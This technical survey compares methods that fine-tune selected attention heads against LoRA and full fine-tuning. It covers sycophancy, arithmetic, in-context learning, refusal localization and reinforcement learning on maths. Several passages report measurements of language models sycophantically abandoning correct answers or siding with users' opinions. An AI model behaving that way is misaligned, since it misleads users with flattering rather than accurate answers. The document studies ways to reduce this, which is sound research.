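| | LoRA, all heads | 2.0 | 95 | 97 |

With the familiar prompt, tuning 32 heads and using LoRA on all heads work about equally well, given that the test has only 100 questions. With the new prompt, the model with 32 tuned heads is less accurate than it was before training, while LoRA on all heads still works almost perfectly. Every reply from both models contained a readable answer, so formatting doesn't explain the drop.

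Mytsyk and colleagues conclude that tuning 32 heads on a single instruction format teaches behaviour that doesn't transfer. That is plausible, but the restricted version also used twice the learning rate and two matrices per head instead of four, and each method had only one training run. The chosen heads were relevant, since switching them off reduced the model's preference for the user's answer to 0.43, compared with 0.59 for a random 32.

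The paper's own method, reinforcement learning with a reward computed without correct answers, reduced the share of changed answers from 23% to 4% with the ordinary prompt and improved accuracy under pressure with both prompts. It was about as effective as the two LoRA baselines but used about eighty times as much computation. A third baseline, a search-based method called SMART, only reduced the share to 17%.

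Selecting the heads also took a lot of computation. Training took 112 seconds with the chosen heads and 155 seconds with all of them, but neither time includes the path patching used to score the heads, which needed 73,728 passes. Even at 100 tokens per pass, that is about four times as much computation as the training itself.

Results on Llama 2-13B and SmolLM3 suggest that training selected heads limits damage mainly because it trains less of the model, since training random heads or using ordinary LoRA also limits damage. When only a few heads are trained, selecting them makes training more effective against the kind of pressure it used. The case for selecting heads would be stronger if Chen and colleagues had tested the models with random heads trained on StrategyQA and GSM8K, and if full fine-tuning at $5 \times 10^{-7}$ had still damaged a Llama model.

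### Agreeing with the user's opinions

Another kind of sycophancy is choosing whatever answer matches the user's stated views. Chen and colleagues tested this on survey questions about language research, politics and philosophy, without training the model on them. *A Few Bad Neurons* (O'Brien, Seto and colleagues, January 2026) used the same three question sets to compare pinpoint tuning with its own method on Google's Gemma-2 models. That method trains about 3% of the neurons in the feed-forward networks, chosen with the help of a classifier that detects sycophancy. The synthetic-data baseline fine-tunes the model on questions where the user's opinion has nothing to do with the correct answer. The table gives the percentage of answers that side with the user, so lower is better.

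| Model | Training | Language research | Politics | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-13B | None | 85.7 | 70.1 | 95.0 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 82.0 | 66.3 | 94.3 |
| | Pinpoint tuning | 84.0 | 66.3 | 94.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 91.3 | 50.2 | 90.4 |
| | Synthetic data | 49.3 | 49.1 | 79.7 |
| | Pinpoint tuning | 89.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 |
| | Selected neurons | 50.0 | 79.6 | 50.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 98.6 | 74.2 | 98.7 |
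| | Synthetic data | 98.6 | 74.6 | 98.7 |
| | Pinpoint tuning | 98.7 | 74.0 | 99.3 |
| | Selected neurons | 83.4 | 86.1 | 60.8 |

Pinpoint tuning has almost no effect on any of the three models. Full fine-tuning on the same conversations did no better on Llama, so the cause is more likely the narrow training data than the small number of heads tuned. Training a model to defend correct answers apparently does little to help it resist a user's opinions on questions with no correct answer.

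Neuron tuning changes the scores much more, but not always for the better, since agreement on politics rises on both models. O'Brien and colleagues may have swapped the politics and philosophy scores for their own method. With the two exchanged, every score improves, and the 2B model's results become nearly identical to those for synthetic data. Scores of about 50% are also ambiguous, because a model picking between two options at random would get the same.

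Pinpoint tuning did slightly better on Syco-Bench, a set of four tests of flattery and deference. It improved all four scores on the 9B model, and the pinpoint-tuned model accepted users' delusional statements less often than the neuron-tuned model did. On another set of 53 open-ended questions, both models scored exactly the same with pinpoint tuning as without training.

The Gemma runs are a loose reproduction of the original procedure. O'Brien and colleagues generated the training conversations with a 7B Llama model, and the label on their loss curves suggests that they combined pinpoint tuning with LoRA. They tuned 48 heads in both models because the benefit had levelled off near 32 in the original study, but that result came from a model with 1,600 heads. Gemma-2-2B has only 208, so they tuned 23% of its heads, compared with 7% in the 9B model. They did not test whether the Gemma models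 keep a correct answer when the user objects, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the main finding on Llama and Mistral.

### Steering heads linked to human values

*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) looks for heads linked to honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and three qualities of style. It finds and steers these heads in much the same way as inference-time intervention. Because it trains no heads, it isn't a second test of head weight tuning, despite the similar aim.

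The steering slightly raises honesty on TruthfulQA, as judged by another language model, from 61% to 64% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 68% to 73% on Qwen3-8B and from 62% to 69% on Yi-1.5-9B. Suppressing heads has a larger effect. When Ma and colleagues nearly silenced the 15% of heads most predictive of honesty in the Llama model, its honesty score fell to 14%, compared with an average of 40% when they suppressed random heads.

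They also report that suppressing these heads doesn't change how well the model predicts ordinary text, which would suggest that the heads do little else. But on four models and two sets of text, the error measure is identical to two decimal places whether they suppress the chosen heads, random heads or none. Suppressing 15% of heads should have at least some effect, so the suppression may not have been active in that test.

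The study compares steering with two methods that update the model's weights. Steering scores 3 to 10 points higher on harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness, but Ma and colleagues limited the other two methods to a single step of adaptation, which left them within three points of the untrained model on every score.

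## Improving arithmetic by retraining selected heads or the whole model

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, retrained 32 attention heads in Llama 2 models to improve arithmetic. Scores on maths word problems rose slightly more than with full fine-tuning, and scores on other subjects barely changed. But their full fine-tuning baseline was weak, and they didn't try LoRA or randomly chosen heads. Later experiments with these comparisons gave conflicting results on how much the choice of heads matters.

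### Finding the heads used for arithmetic

Zhang and colleagues built sentences that end just before the result of a calculation, such as "42 plus 34 is equal to". They kept the ones Llama 2 completed correctly and paired each with a version that has no calculation, for example by changing "plus" to "nothing". They then used path patching to measure how much each head and feed-forward network contributes to the model's score for the right answer.

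Fewer than 5% of heads lowered the score by more than 5% when patched. In Llama 2-7B, these heads are mostly in layers 12 to 17. Some attend mainly to the numbers and others to the operator. The feed-forward networks start to matter at about layer 17, which suggests that the heads collect the numbers and the operation, and the later feed-forward networks compute the result.

Switching off the top ten heads cut accuracy on the generated sentences by 69%, while switching off random heads changed it by no more than about 2%. On SVAMP, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 11.8% without the key heads. Accuracy on the humanities part of MMLU hardly changed, at 42.6% compared with 42.9%. This is good evidence that the model needs these heads to calculate, but training them may not be the best way to improve its arithmetic, since the errors could arise elsewhere.

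### Tuning 32 heads against full fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues call their version of head weight tuning precise fine-tuning. It retrains all four matrices of the 32 highest-ranked heads. The training data combines the training sets of GSM8K, SVAMP and two sets of simpler word problems, AddSub and SingleEq. Precise and full fine-tuning each made two passes over this data. The researchers used MMLU and CSQA, another question-answering benchmark, to measure side effects.

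| Model | Training | Parameters trained | GSM8K | AddSub | SingleEq | SVAMP | MMLU | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | None | – | 14.6 | 30.5 | 65.4 | 34.7 | 46.0 | 59.8 |
| | Full | 6.7 billion | 24.6 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 54.0 |
| | 32 heads | 67 million | 27.4 | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.8 | 46.4 | 59.6 |
| Llama 2-13B | None | – | 28.7 | 33.7 | 76.6 | 45.7 | 54.8 | 67.3 |
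| | Full | 13.0 billion | 44.6 | 62.2 | 79.8 | 62.8 | 50.2 | 62.0 |
| | 32 heads | 84 million | 46.3 | 61.1 | 82.2 | 66.6 | 55.0 | 67.2 |

On each model, tuning 32 heads beats full fine-tuning by an average of 1.7 points across the four maths benchmarks, though full fine-tuning is better on AddSub. The difference in side effects is clearer, as full fine-tuning lowers MMLU and CSQA scores by 4.6 to 5.8 points, while tuning 32 heads changes them by at most 0.4 points.

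Tuning selected heads is also faster than full fine-tuning. The 7B model processed 50 examples per second instead of 15, so two passes over GSM8K's training problems would take about 5 minutes instead of 17, not counting path patching.

Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. The 2.8-point lead on GSM8K with the 7B model amounts to about 37 of the 1,319 test questions, and each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. That lead is therefore suggestive at best, but the drops in MMLU scores after full fine-tuning are too large to be sampling error.

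### Adding feed-forward networks

Zhang and colleagues also tried retraining different numbers of heads, with and without whole feed-forward networks. One feed-forward network in Llama 2-7B has 135 million weights, slightly more than 64 heads combined.

| Parts trained | Parameters (millions) | Examples per second | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads | 17 | 58 | 25.4 | 45.1 |
| 16 heads | 33 | 52 | 26.5 | 45.8 |
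| 32 heads | 67 | 50 | 27.4 | 46.4 |
| 48 heads | 101 | 46 | 27.4 | 46.4 |
| 64 heads | 134 | 40 | 27.3 | 45.5 |
| 32 heads, 1 feed-forward network | 202 | 44 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| 32 heads, 2 feed-forward networks | 338 | 38 | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| 32 heads, 3 feed-forward networks | 473 | 31 | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| 32 heads, 6 feed-forward networks | 879 | 26 | 28.2 | 44.9 |
| 32 heads, all feed-forward networks | 4,396 | 19 | 29.2 | 43.9 |

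Tuning heads alone produces most of the improvement. Tuning eight heads raises GSM8K by 10.8 points, and tuning 32 raises it by 12.8. Also tuning every feed-forward network adds only another 1.8 points, while training 4.3 billion more parameters and lowering MMLU by 2.5 points. No run tuned only the feed-forward networks, so tuning them without the heads might have worked just as well.

The last row is hard to reconcile with the full fine-tuning result. Training 32 heads and all the feed-forward networks updates about 65% of the model, yet it beats full fine-tuning by 4.6 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MMLU. The extra parameters that full fine-tuning updates are almost all in the other 992 heads and the embeddings. Either training those does a lot of harm, or the training settings were poorly suited to full fine-tuning.

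One setting that differs is the scale of the gradients, which Zhang and colleagues multiply by the number of heads in the layer divided by the number they tune there. A head tuned alone in its layer therefore gets gradients 32 times as large. This would amount to a much higher learning rate for the selected heads with plain gradient descent, but would make almost no difference with Adam-type optimizers, which adjust for the size of the gradients.

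### How weak the full fine-tuning baseline was

*S²FT* (Yang, Leng and colleagues, 2024) reports far better results from full fine-tuning of the same model, Llama 2-7B. The fully fine-tuned model scored 47.5% on GSM8K and 62.5% on SVAMP, compared with 24.6% and 50.3% in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The LoRA baseline in *S²FT* scored 44.0% on GSM8K, well above precise fine-tuning, and 59.2% on SVAMP. The two papers used different training data, which may explain much of the gap. Still, Zhang and colleagues' ranking of methods that all score below 30% on GSM8K may not hold for a training recipe that gets well above 40%.

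Zhang and colleagues also used the same learning rate, $2 \times 10^{-5}$, for both methods. As in the pinpoint tuning comparison, a lower rate for full fine-tuning might have reduced the drop in MMLU score.

Yang and colleagues compared their method, S²FT, with full fine-tuning and LoRA on Llama 2-7B. Full fine-tuning averaged 72.9% on seven maths benchmarks, S²FT 72.0% and LoRA 70.4%. S²FT trained about 0.8% of the weights, in randomly chosen heads and feed-forward neurons, so training a small part of the model can come close to full fine-tuning on maths without first finding the parts that do arithmetic.

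Yang and colleagues also compared training different matrices while keeping the number of trained parameters the same. Training the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks worked best. Half the parameters that precise fine-tuning trains are in query and key matrices, so many of them may be poorly chosen.

### From short calculations to longer problems

The 7B model's 12.8-point gain on GSM8K shows that tuning heads can help with problems that take several steps, as well as sums like 42 plus 34. But the training data included problems from GSM8K's training set, so the experiment doesn't show whether training only on short calculations would improve results on longer problems.

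Some evidence suggests that simple calculations and GSM8K problems use partly different heads. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their search on GSM8K, six of the top ten heads were the same as before. Switching off those six cut accuracy by 56% on simple calculations and 52% on GSM8K. Switching off the four new ones cut accuracy by only 2% on simple calculations but 26% on GSM8K. The new heads mostly attend to ordinary text instead of numbers and operators. A next step would be to test whether tuning the heads found on GSM8K works better than tuning the arithmetic heads.

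Better arithmetic may also help newer models less. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) looked through wrong answers from Gemma-2 and OLMo-2 models on similar problems and found that most errors were in the solution's logic. In one case, the model failed to extract a necessary fact from the question.

### Selecting the parts that favour correct reasoning

Prakash and colleagues therefore select parts of the model by their effect on whole solutions. They generate a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and find the token at which the incorrect one goes wrong. They then learn which query, key and value heads and feed-forward neurons most favour the right token when their outputs are doubled. Finally, they train only those parts, for up to 50 steps, to prefer the right token.

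The problems come from GSM-Symbolic, which turns GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over three runs for selected parts and all parts.

| Model | No training | Selected parts | All parts | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 |
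| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 |

Training all parts on the same tokens gave results within 1.2 points of training only the selected ones, so the gains seem to come from choosing which tokens to train on. With all parts trained, none of the four models lost more than 0.6 points on MMLU, TriviaQA or TruthfulQA, so updating the whole model doesn't have to damage other abilities the way it did in the arithmetic experiment.

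LoRA did better on two models and worse on two, but it was trained on ordinary solutions instead of the selected tokens. It was also very sensitive to the learning rate. On Gemma-2-9B, it scored 85.0% at $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and 66.8% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

The training and test problems share the same templates, so some of the improvement could be specific to those templates. Prakash and colleagues report changing 1.59% of components in Gemma-2-2B, but these include the query matrices of about 180 of the model's 208 heads. The percentage is small because most components are feed-forward neurons.

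### Tuning 10% of heads in newer models

*ALPS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects the 10% of heads whose weights changed most during fine-tuning, then goes back to the original model and trains it with the other 90% of heads frozen. The maths runs use MathInstruct, a dataset of maths instructions. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then on the harder MATH benchmark.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
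|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17.8 / 4.6 | 31.8 / 16.7 | 63.0 / 20.5 |
| None | 23.4 / 5.2 | 33.2 / 13.8 | 64.1 / 15.5 |
| Random 10% | 22.8 / 5.0 | 35.0 / 14.6 | 62.4 / 23.5 |
| ALPS's 10% | 23.7 / 7.3 | 34.3 / 17.1 | 64.1 / 22.5 |
| LoRA | 23.7 / 5.9 | 34.2 / 15.4 | 62.9 / 24.1 |

The row with no heads trained also shows a fine-tuned model, so these runs apparently trained the feed-forward networks too. On GSM8K, freezing all heads works about as well as training the 10% that ALPS selects. On MATH, training the selected heads scores 2 to 7 points higher than freezing all heads, but training random heads scores slightly higher still on the 8B model. ALPS and LoRA score similarly on GSM8K, and each has the higher MATH score on at least one model.

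A later method, P2D, freezes the feed-forward networks and provides much stronger evidence for selecting heads. In *From Parameters to Data*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) briefly train a copy of the model on 100 examples and again pick the 10% of heads whose weights change most. The table shows GSM8K accuracy after training on the full dataset, averaged over three runs. LoRA uses rank 128 so that it has about as many parameters as the selected heads.

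| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3 | 65.7 | 48.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.6 | 84.9 | 68.6 |
| LoRA | 80.1 | 82.6 | 67.3 |
| LoFiT | 79.2 | 81.5 | 66.1 |
| Random 10% of heads | 68.1 | 70.5 | 58.3 |
| P2D's 10% of heads | 83.0 | 86.1 | 69.5 |

P2D beats full fine-tuning by about a point and LoRA by 2 to 4 points. It beats tuning random heads by 11 to 16 points, a far larger gap than in the ALPS experiment. ALPS also left the feed-forward networks trainable, which could have compensated for badly chosen heads. That can't explain why tuning random heads worked so well against sycophancy, because the feed-forward networks were frozen there too.

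The LoFiT scores are also oddly consistent. Across three tasks, three models and five ways of choosing the training data, LoFiT trails LoRA by between 0.67 and 1.81 points in all 45 comparisons, and by exactly 0.89 points in 12 of them. Separate training runs would normally vary more. These figures are a poor basis for concluding that LoFiT nearly matches full fine-tuning on maths, especially given its shortfall on SVAMP in its own paper. An independent rerun with random heads would be the most useful check on P2D.

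P2D's advantage over LoRA may partly reflect the learning rate. The paper lists a single starting rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, which is common for full fine-tuning. If LoRA used it too, it was probably undertrained, since LoRA needs a much higher rate. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (Zuo, Huang and Wang, 2026) shows how much learning rates can matter. With LoRA in only 8 of its 28 layers, chosen by switching off parts of each layer, Qwen2.5-1.5B averaged 47.8% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 45.5% with LoRA in all layers. But with LoRA+, which uses different learning rates for LoRA's two matrices, the model reached 47.3% in the all-layer setup.

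Selecting heads didn't prevent side effects in P2D's own test. After training on general conversations, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score fell from 74.2% to 67.5% with P2D, to 63.1% with LoRA and to 56.3% with full fine-tuning. P2D's loss of almost seven points was the smallest of the three, but it was larger than the loss from full fine-tuning in the Llama 2 arithmetic experiment.

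## What a fixed head offset can and cannot change

The offsets in a layer together add one vector to the residual stream, the same for every token of every input, however many heads receive them. They therefore can't change where their own layer attends or push one question differently from another, whereas LoRA can do both. But later parts of the network can respond differently to the same vector. In several reinforcement-learning experiments on maths, one fixed vector per layer came within a few points of full fine-tuning.

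### One vector per layer

Let $S$ be the set of heads in a layer that receive offsets. The layer's attention block then updates the residual stream as follows:

$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \sum_{i=1}^{32} W_O^{i}\left(z_t^{i} + v^{i}\,[i \in S]\right) = x_t + \sum_{i=1}^{32} W_O^{i} z_t^{i} + c, \qquad c = \sum_{i \in S} W_O^{i} v^{i}$$

The bracket equals 1 for selected heads and 0 for the rest. The vector $c$ contains only frozen weights and learned offsets, so it is the same for every token and every input. Li and colleagues pointed this out for inference-time intervention, whose vectors have the same form.

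Adding $c$ is the same as giving the output matrix $W_O$ a bias, a fixed vector added after the matrix multiplication. Li and colleagues released a Llama 2-7B model with its edits stored as biases, so it runs without special code. A bias can take more storage than the offsets it replaces, because it has 4,096 numbers per layer even when it comes from a single head's 128-number offset.

The choice of heads restricts which vectors $c$ can be. One head can write to at most 128 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, and $k$ heads to at most $128k$. LoFiT's larger budget on Llama 2-7B averages three heads per layer, or 384 dimensions. With offsets on all 32 heads in a layer, $c$ could be any vector, provided $W_O$ is invertible. Doing this in every layer would take 131,072 numbers. LoFiT's accuracy generally levels off at 10 to 20% of heads.

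On CLUTRR, random heads did almost as well as selected ones, which suggests that many different vectors help with that task. If only one vector helped, and it pointed in a random direction, three heads could reproduce only a component about 31% of its length ($\sqrt{384/4096}$), so random heads would do badly.

Restricting $c$ to selected heads can help when the vectors are untrained. Li and colleagues found that steering selected heads scored 42.3% on a combined measure of truthfulness and informativeness, compared with 35.4% for steering all heads, each at its best strength. Training could shrink the unhelpful offsets instead.

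### An example with two heads

Suppose the residual stream has four numbers and each of two heads outputs two. The output matrices and offsets below are made up:

$$W_O^{1} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&1\\0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad W_O^{2} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\\1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \quad v^{1} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}, \quad v^{2} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first offset adds $(2, 3, -1, 0)$ to the residual stream and the second adds $(3, 1, 4, 0)$, so $c = (5, 4, 3, 0)$. Neither head can write to the fourth number, so no offset on these heads can change it.

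| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Output of head 1 | (1, 0) | (−4, 1) |
| Output of head 2 | (0, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Sum the heads write, no offsets | (3, 2, 2, 0) | (−5, −4, 3, 0) |
| Sum the heads write, with offsets | (8, 6, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 6, 0) |
| Change due to the offsets | (5, 4, 3, 0) | (5, 4, 3, 0) |
| Change from doubling head 1 instead | (1, 2, 0, 0) | (−4, −7, 1, 0) |

The offsets change both tokens identically, while doubling head 1 pushes them in nearly opposite directions.

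Suppose a neuron in the same layer's feed-forward network subtracts 4 from the first number and outputs the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. If we ignore what was already in the residual stream, the offsets raise the neuron's output from 0 to 4 on token A and leave it at 0 on token B. A fixed vector can therefore switch on a computation for some inputs and not others, but only if the frozen network already distinguishes them.

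In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly this happens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B by adding a trained vector after one layer and comparing each token's shift in later layers with the average shift. One layer later, the cosine similarity was at least 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). For vectors added early in the network, it eventually fell to about 0.3.

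### Edits that depend on the input

The other methods make edits that vary with the input:

| Edit | Change it makes | Varies with the input | Can change attention in its own layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head offset | adds $W_O v$ | no | no |
| Head scaling | adds $W_O(A \odot z)$ | yes | no |
| LoReFT | adds $R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$ | yes | no |
| LoRA on the value matrix | adds $BAx$ to each value | yes | no |
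| LoRA on the query or key matrix | adds $BAx$ to each query or key | yes | yes |

All five can change attention in later layers, because those layers read the altered residual stream.

A head offset is equivalent to a fixed change in the head's values. The attention weights $a_{ts}$ sum to one, so a constant $u$ added to every value comes out unchanged:

$$\sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\,(W_V x_s + u) = z_t + u$$

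LoRA on the value matrix replaces the constant offset $u$ with an offset that depends on the token. This may be enough for some tasks. In *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025) trained LoRA only on the value matrices of selected heads, and only at the positions of image tokens. On tests of locating objects in images, this method matched or came close to ordinary LoRA. It also did better than adapting keys alone or keys and values together.

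Researchers have also debated the limits of prefix-tuning, which trains a few artificial tokens at the start of the prompt. Petrov and colleagues (2023) argued that it can only add a bias to attention outputs, though this bias varies with the query, unlike a head offset. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefix-tuning can change attention patterns considerably and still perform badly, so an inability to redirect attention can't be the main problem. Similarly, poor LoFiT results may not always be due to its fixed offsets.

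### Training only where heads attend

Attention behaviour fine-tuning changes exactly what an offset leaves alone. Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, used prompts with four labelled examples followed by a text to classify. Some heads, called induction heads, attend from the end of such a prompt to the labels in the examples. The training loss rewards them for attending to the correct label and penalizes attention to others:

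$$\mathcal{L} = A \sum_{j \in \text{wrong}} \alpha_j + B \sum_{j \in \text{right}} (1 - \alpha_j)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on the label at position $j$, and $A$ and $B$ balance the two terms. The loss covers only the heads that put enough attention on the labels, but training updates the query and key matrices of every head, so the method doesn't limit training to a few heads. The loss never uses the model's final answer.

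With 512 training prompts per dataset, changing only where heads attend raised average accuracy across eight datasets from 66.6% to 80.2% on Llama 3 8B, and from 50.1% to 67.7% on GPT2-XL. Scaling the heads' outputs also works on similar tasks.

Cho and colleagues also compared their loss with LoRA trained on the final answers, using models compressed to four bits. "Other" means datasets the model didn't train on.

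| Model | No training | LoRA, same dataset | LoRA, other | Attention loss, same dataset | Attention loss, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 66.0 | 78.3 | 61.7 | 72.5 | 64.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 15B | 72.6 | 78.3 | 63.6 | 78.2 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 33B | 75.3 | 82.1 | 62.2 | 79.6 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3, 56B | 71.0 | 82.8 | 64.9 | 79.5 | 67.3 |

LoRA usually improves results on the training dataset more than the attention loss does, but it also harms results on other datasets more. Both methods make every model worse on other datasets, so training only attention patterns doesn't prevent side effects. The 8B result also depends heavily on the setup, because the same attention loss reached 80.2% without the compression.

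### Refusing harmful requests

An edit's ability to respond to the input can matter for refusal, because a model should refuse harmful requests but answer harmless ones. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) reports that Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a single direction in the residual stream that strongly controls refusal. Adding this direction makes the model refuse harmless requests too. Lee and colleagues (2024) addressed this by adding a refusal vector only when the model's hidden state matches a learned condition. A head offset has no such condition, so it relies on the frozen network to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

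Zong and colleagues tested where safety training stores refusal. They copied weights from a safety-trained model into a counterpart without that training, then counted the counterpart's refusals on 30 prompts per benchmark that only the safety-trained model had refused before copying. The table gives these counts.

| Model receiving the weights | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
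|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| | Feed-forward | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Feed-forward | 21 | 4 | 17 |

Feed-forward weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as attention weights. When Zong and colleagues added feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers, layers 8 to 11 helped most in all six searches. Copying all the feed-forward weights also made the first model refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

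The comparison somewhat favours the feed-forward networks, because in Llama-3.1-8B they have about four times as many weights as the attention blocks. The two Llama models also differ in more than safety training, because the safety-trained one started from the instruction-tuned version and the other is the base model.

Still, the results give reason to doubt that retraining a few heads could reproduce all of safety training. They are weaker evidence about offsets, because a vector written by an attention head can trigger a computation in the feed-forward networks that follow, so a small edit may switch on a behaviour that training stored elsewhere.

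### Capacity and the amount of training data

Small edits should also fall behind as training data grows. Thinking Machines trained LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 on large sets of instructions and reasoning examples. High-rank LoRA learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Lower-rank runs followed the same curve at first, then learned more slowly, and the lowest ranks slowed soonest.

This is evidence that a small edit can store only so much, but it doesn't show where the limit lies for offsets. That limit probably isn't the main reason LoFiT trailed LoRA on SVAMP. LoFiT's 12,288 offset parameters take up almost 200,000 bits at 16 bits each, and the training set had at most 500 short equations. Even though not all of that storage is usable, the fixed form of the edit seems a more likely cause.

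In Thinking Machines' tests, LoRA worked better on the feed-forward networks than on the attention matrices, and adapting both was no better than adapting the feed-forward networks alone. Attention heads may therefore be a poor place to put trainable parameters for supervised training on broad datasets.

The evidence comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning is less consistent. Thinking Machines found them equal on small and medium-sized datasets. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on Llama 2-7B in which LoRA at ranks 16 and 64 did worse than full fine-tuning on code and maths. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining.

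Alderete and colleagues trained two 400-million-parameter models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, with up to 15 random seeds per setting. At conventional learning rates, full fine-tuning beat LoRA by 2 to 3 points. When they used the same search to tune each method's learning rate, the gap disappeared. They ran that search on only one of the two models, an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once instead of predicting the next token.

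Head edits and LoRA often differ by 2 to 3 points, but few comparisons tuned them equally. The training target mattered more than the method here. Training LoRA to write a one-sentence reason raised accuracy by 4.0 points, even though the reason came after the verdict. Training it to write a content-free sentence of the same length didn't help.

### Fixed vectors and reinforcement learning on maths

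The strongest evidence for fixed vectors comes from reinforcement learning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer and added it to the residual stream at the end of the layer. The model wrote its own solutions and received a reward for each correct answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors contain 131,072 numbers, as many as offsets on all 1,024 heads, so the experiment is a good indication of what offsets could achieve with no limit on the number of heads. Each cell gives two accuracies, the first after training and testing on GSM8K and the second after training and testing on MATH.

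| Model | No training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 4 | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 / 1.5 | 78.9 / 44.5 | 76.5 / 53.7 | 73.8 / 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 / 28.7 | 86.5 / 70.4 | 85.4 / 69.4 | 79.9 / 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 / 0.8 | 76.5 / 27.4 | 74.2 / 24.3 | 70.4 / 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0 / 32.5 | 87.2 / 52.4 | 85.4 / 50.4 | 87.2 / 50.8 |

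On GSM8K, the vectors recover at least 88% of the gain from full fine-tuning. But LoRA beats them by 2.3 to 5.5 points on the first three models, and this gap seems to come from using a fixed vector. The gap doesn't appear on the instruction-tuned model, perhaps because that model already follows instructions and writes out its reasoning.

The absolute gains are less impressive than they look, because the reward requires the answer in a particular format and base models that score around 1% are probably failing to use it. Full fine-tuning scores lower than both smaller methods on MATH with Qwen2.5-1.5B, which suggests poor settings. The exact tie on the instruction-tuned model also calls for some caution, because three different scores each appear twice in the GSM8K results, to two decimal places.

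The later study, *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used larger training runs and six maths benchmarks. With one vector per layer, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 42.9%, compared with 43.8% for full fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 25.8%, compared with 26.4% for full fine-tuning. With a single vector in a middle layer, the Qwen model reached about 40%.

The vectors are added at the ends of layers, whereas head offsets take effect just after attention. This difference in position seems to matter little. On both models, a vector trained just after attention in the final layer worked as well as one added just before that layer. In the Qwen model, much of the vector's benefit came through the feed-forward network, and the values of a single head accounted for most of the rest. Adding a constant to that head's values is the same as giving the head an offset.

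### Whether training adds abilities or draws them out

Sinii and colleagues conclude from the bias-only results that the models could already reason and that training only amplified this ability. Their argument is partly circular because they assume that a fixed vector can amplify existing features but not create new ones. In a follow-up study, they provide better evidence by examining what the vectors do.

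A vector in the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%, mainly by making the model more likely to start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the prompt, with no training, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points. Choosing the most likely token at every step, instead of sampling at random, raised the untrained model's accuracy from 14.3% to 24.8%. With both changes, the untrained model scores about 35%, roughly 70% of the way to the accuracy of full fine-tuning. The model evidently had much of the ability already but often failed to use it.

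Morris and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training only thirteen parameters. At 16 bits each, the parameters hold 208 bits, and Morris and colleagues argue that this is far too little to store new mathematical knowledge. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed the style of its answers, for instance by making them longer. Their own baselines support this, since the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training in another of their experiments, which used a different setup.

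A small edit also has less information to store in reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines estimate that each rewarded attempt provides about one bit, so 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. Rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million parameters on Llama-3.1-8B, and it matched full fine-tuning in their reinforcement-learning runs.

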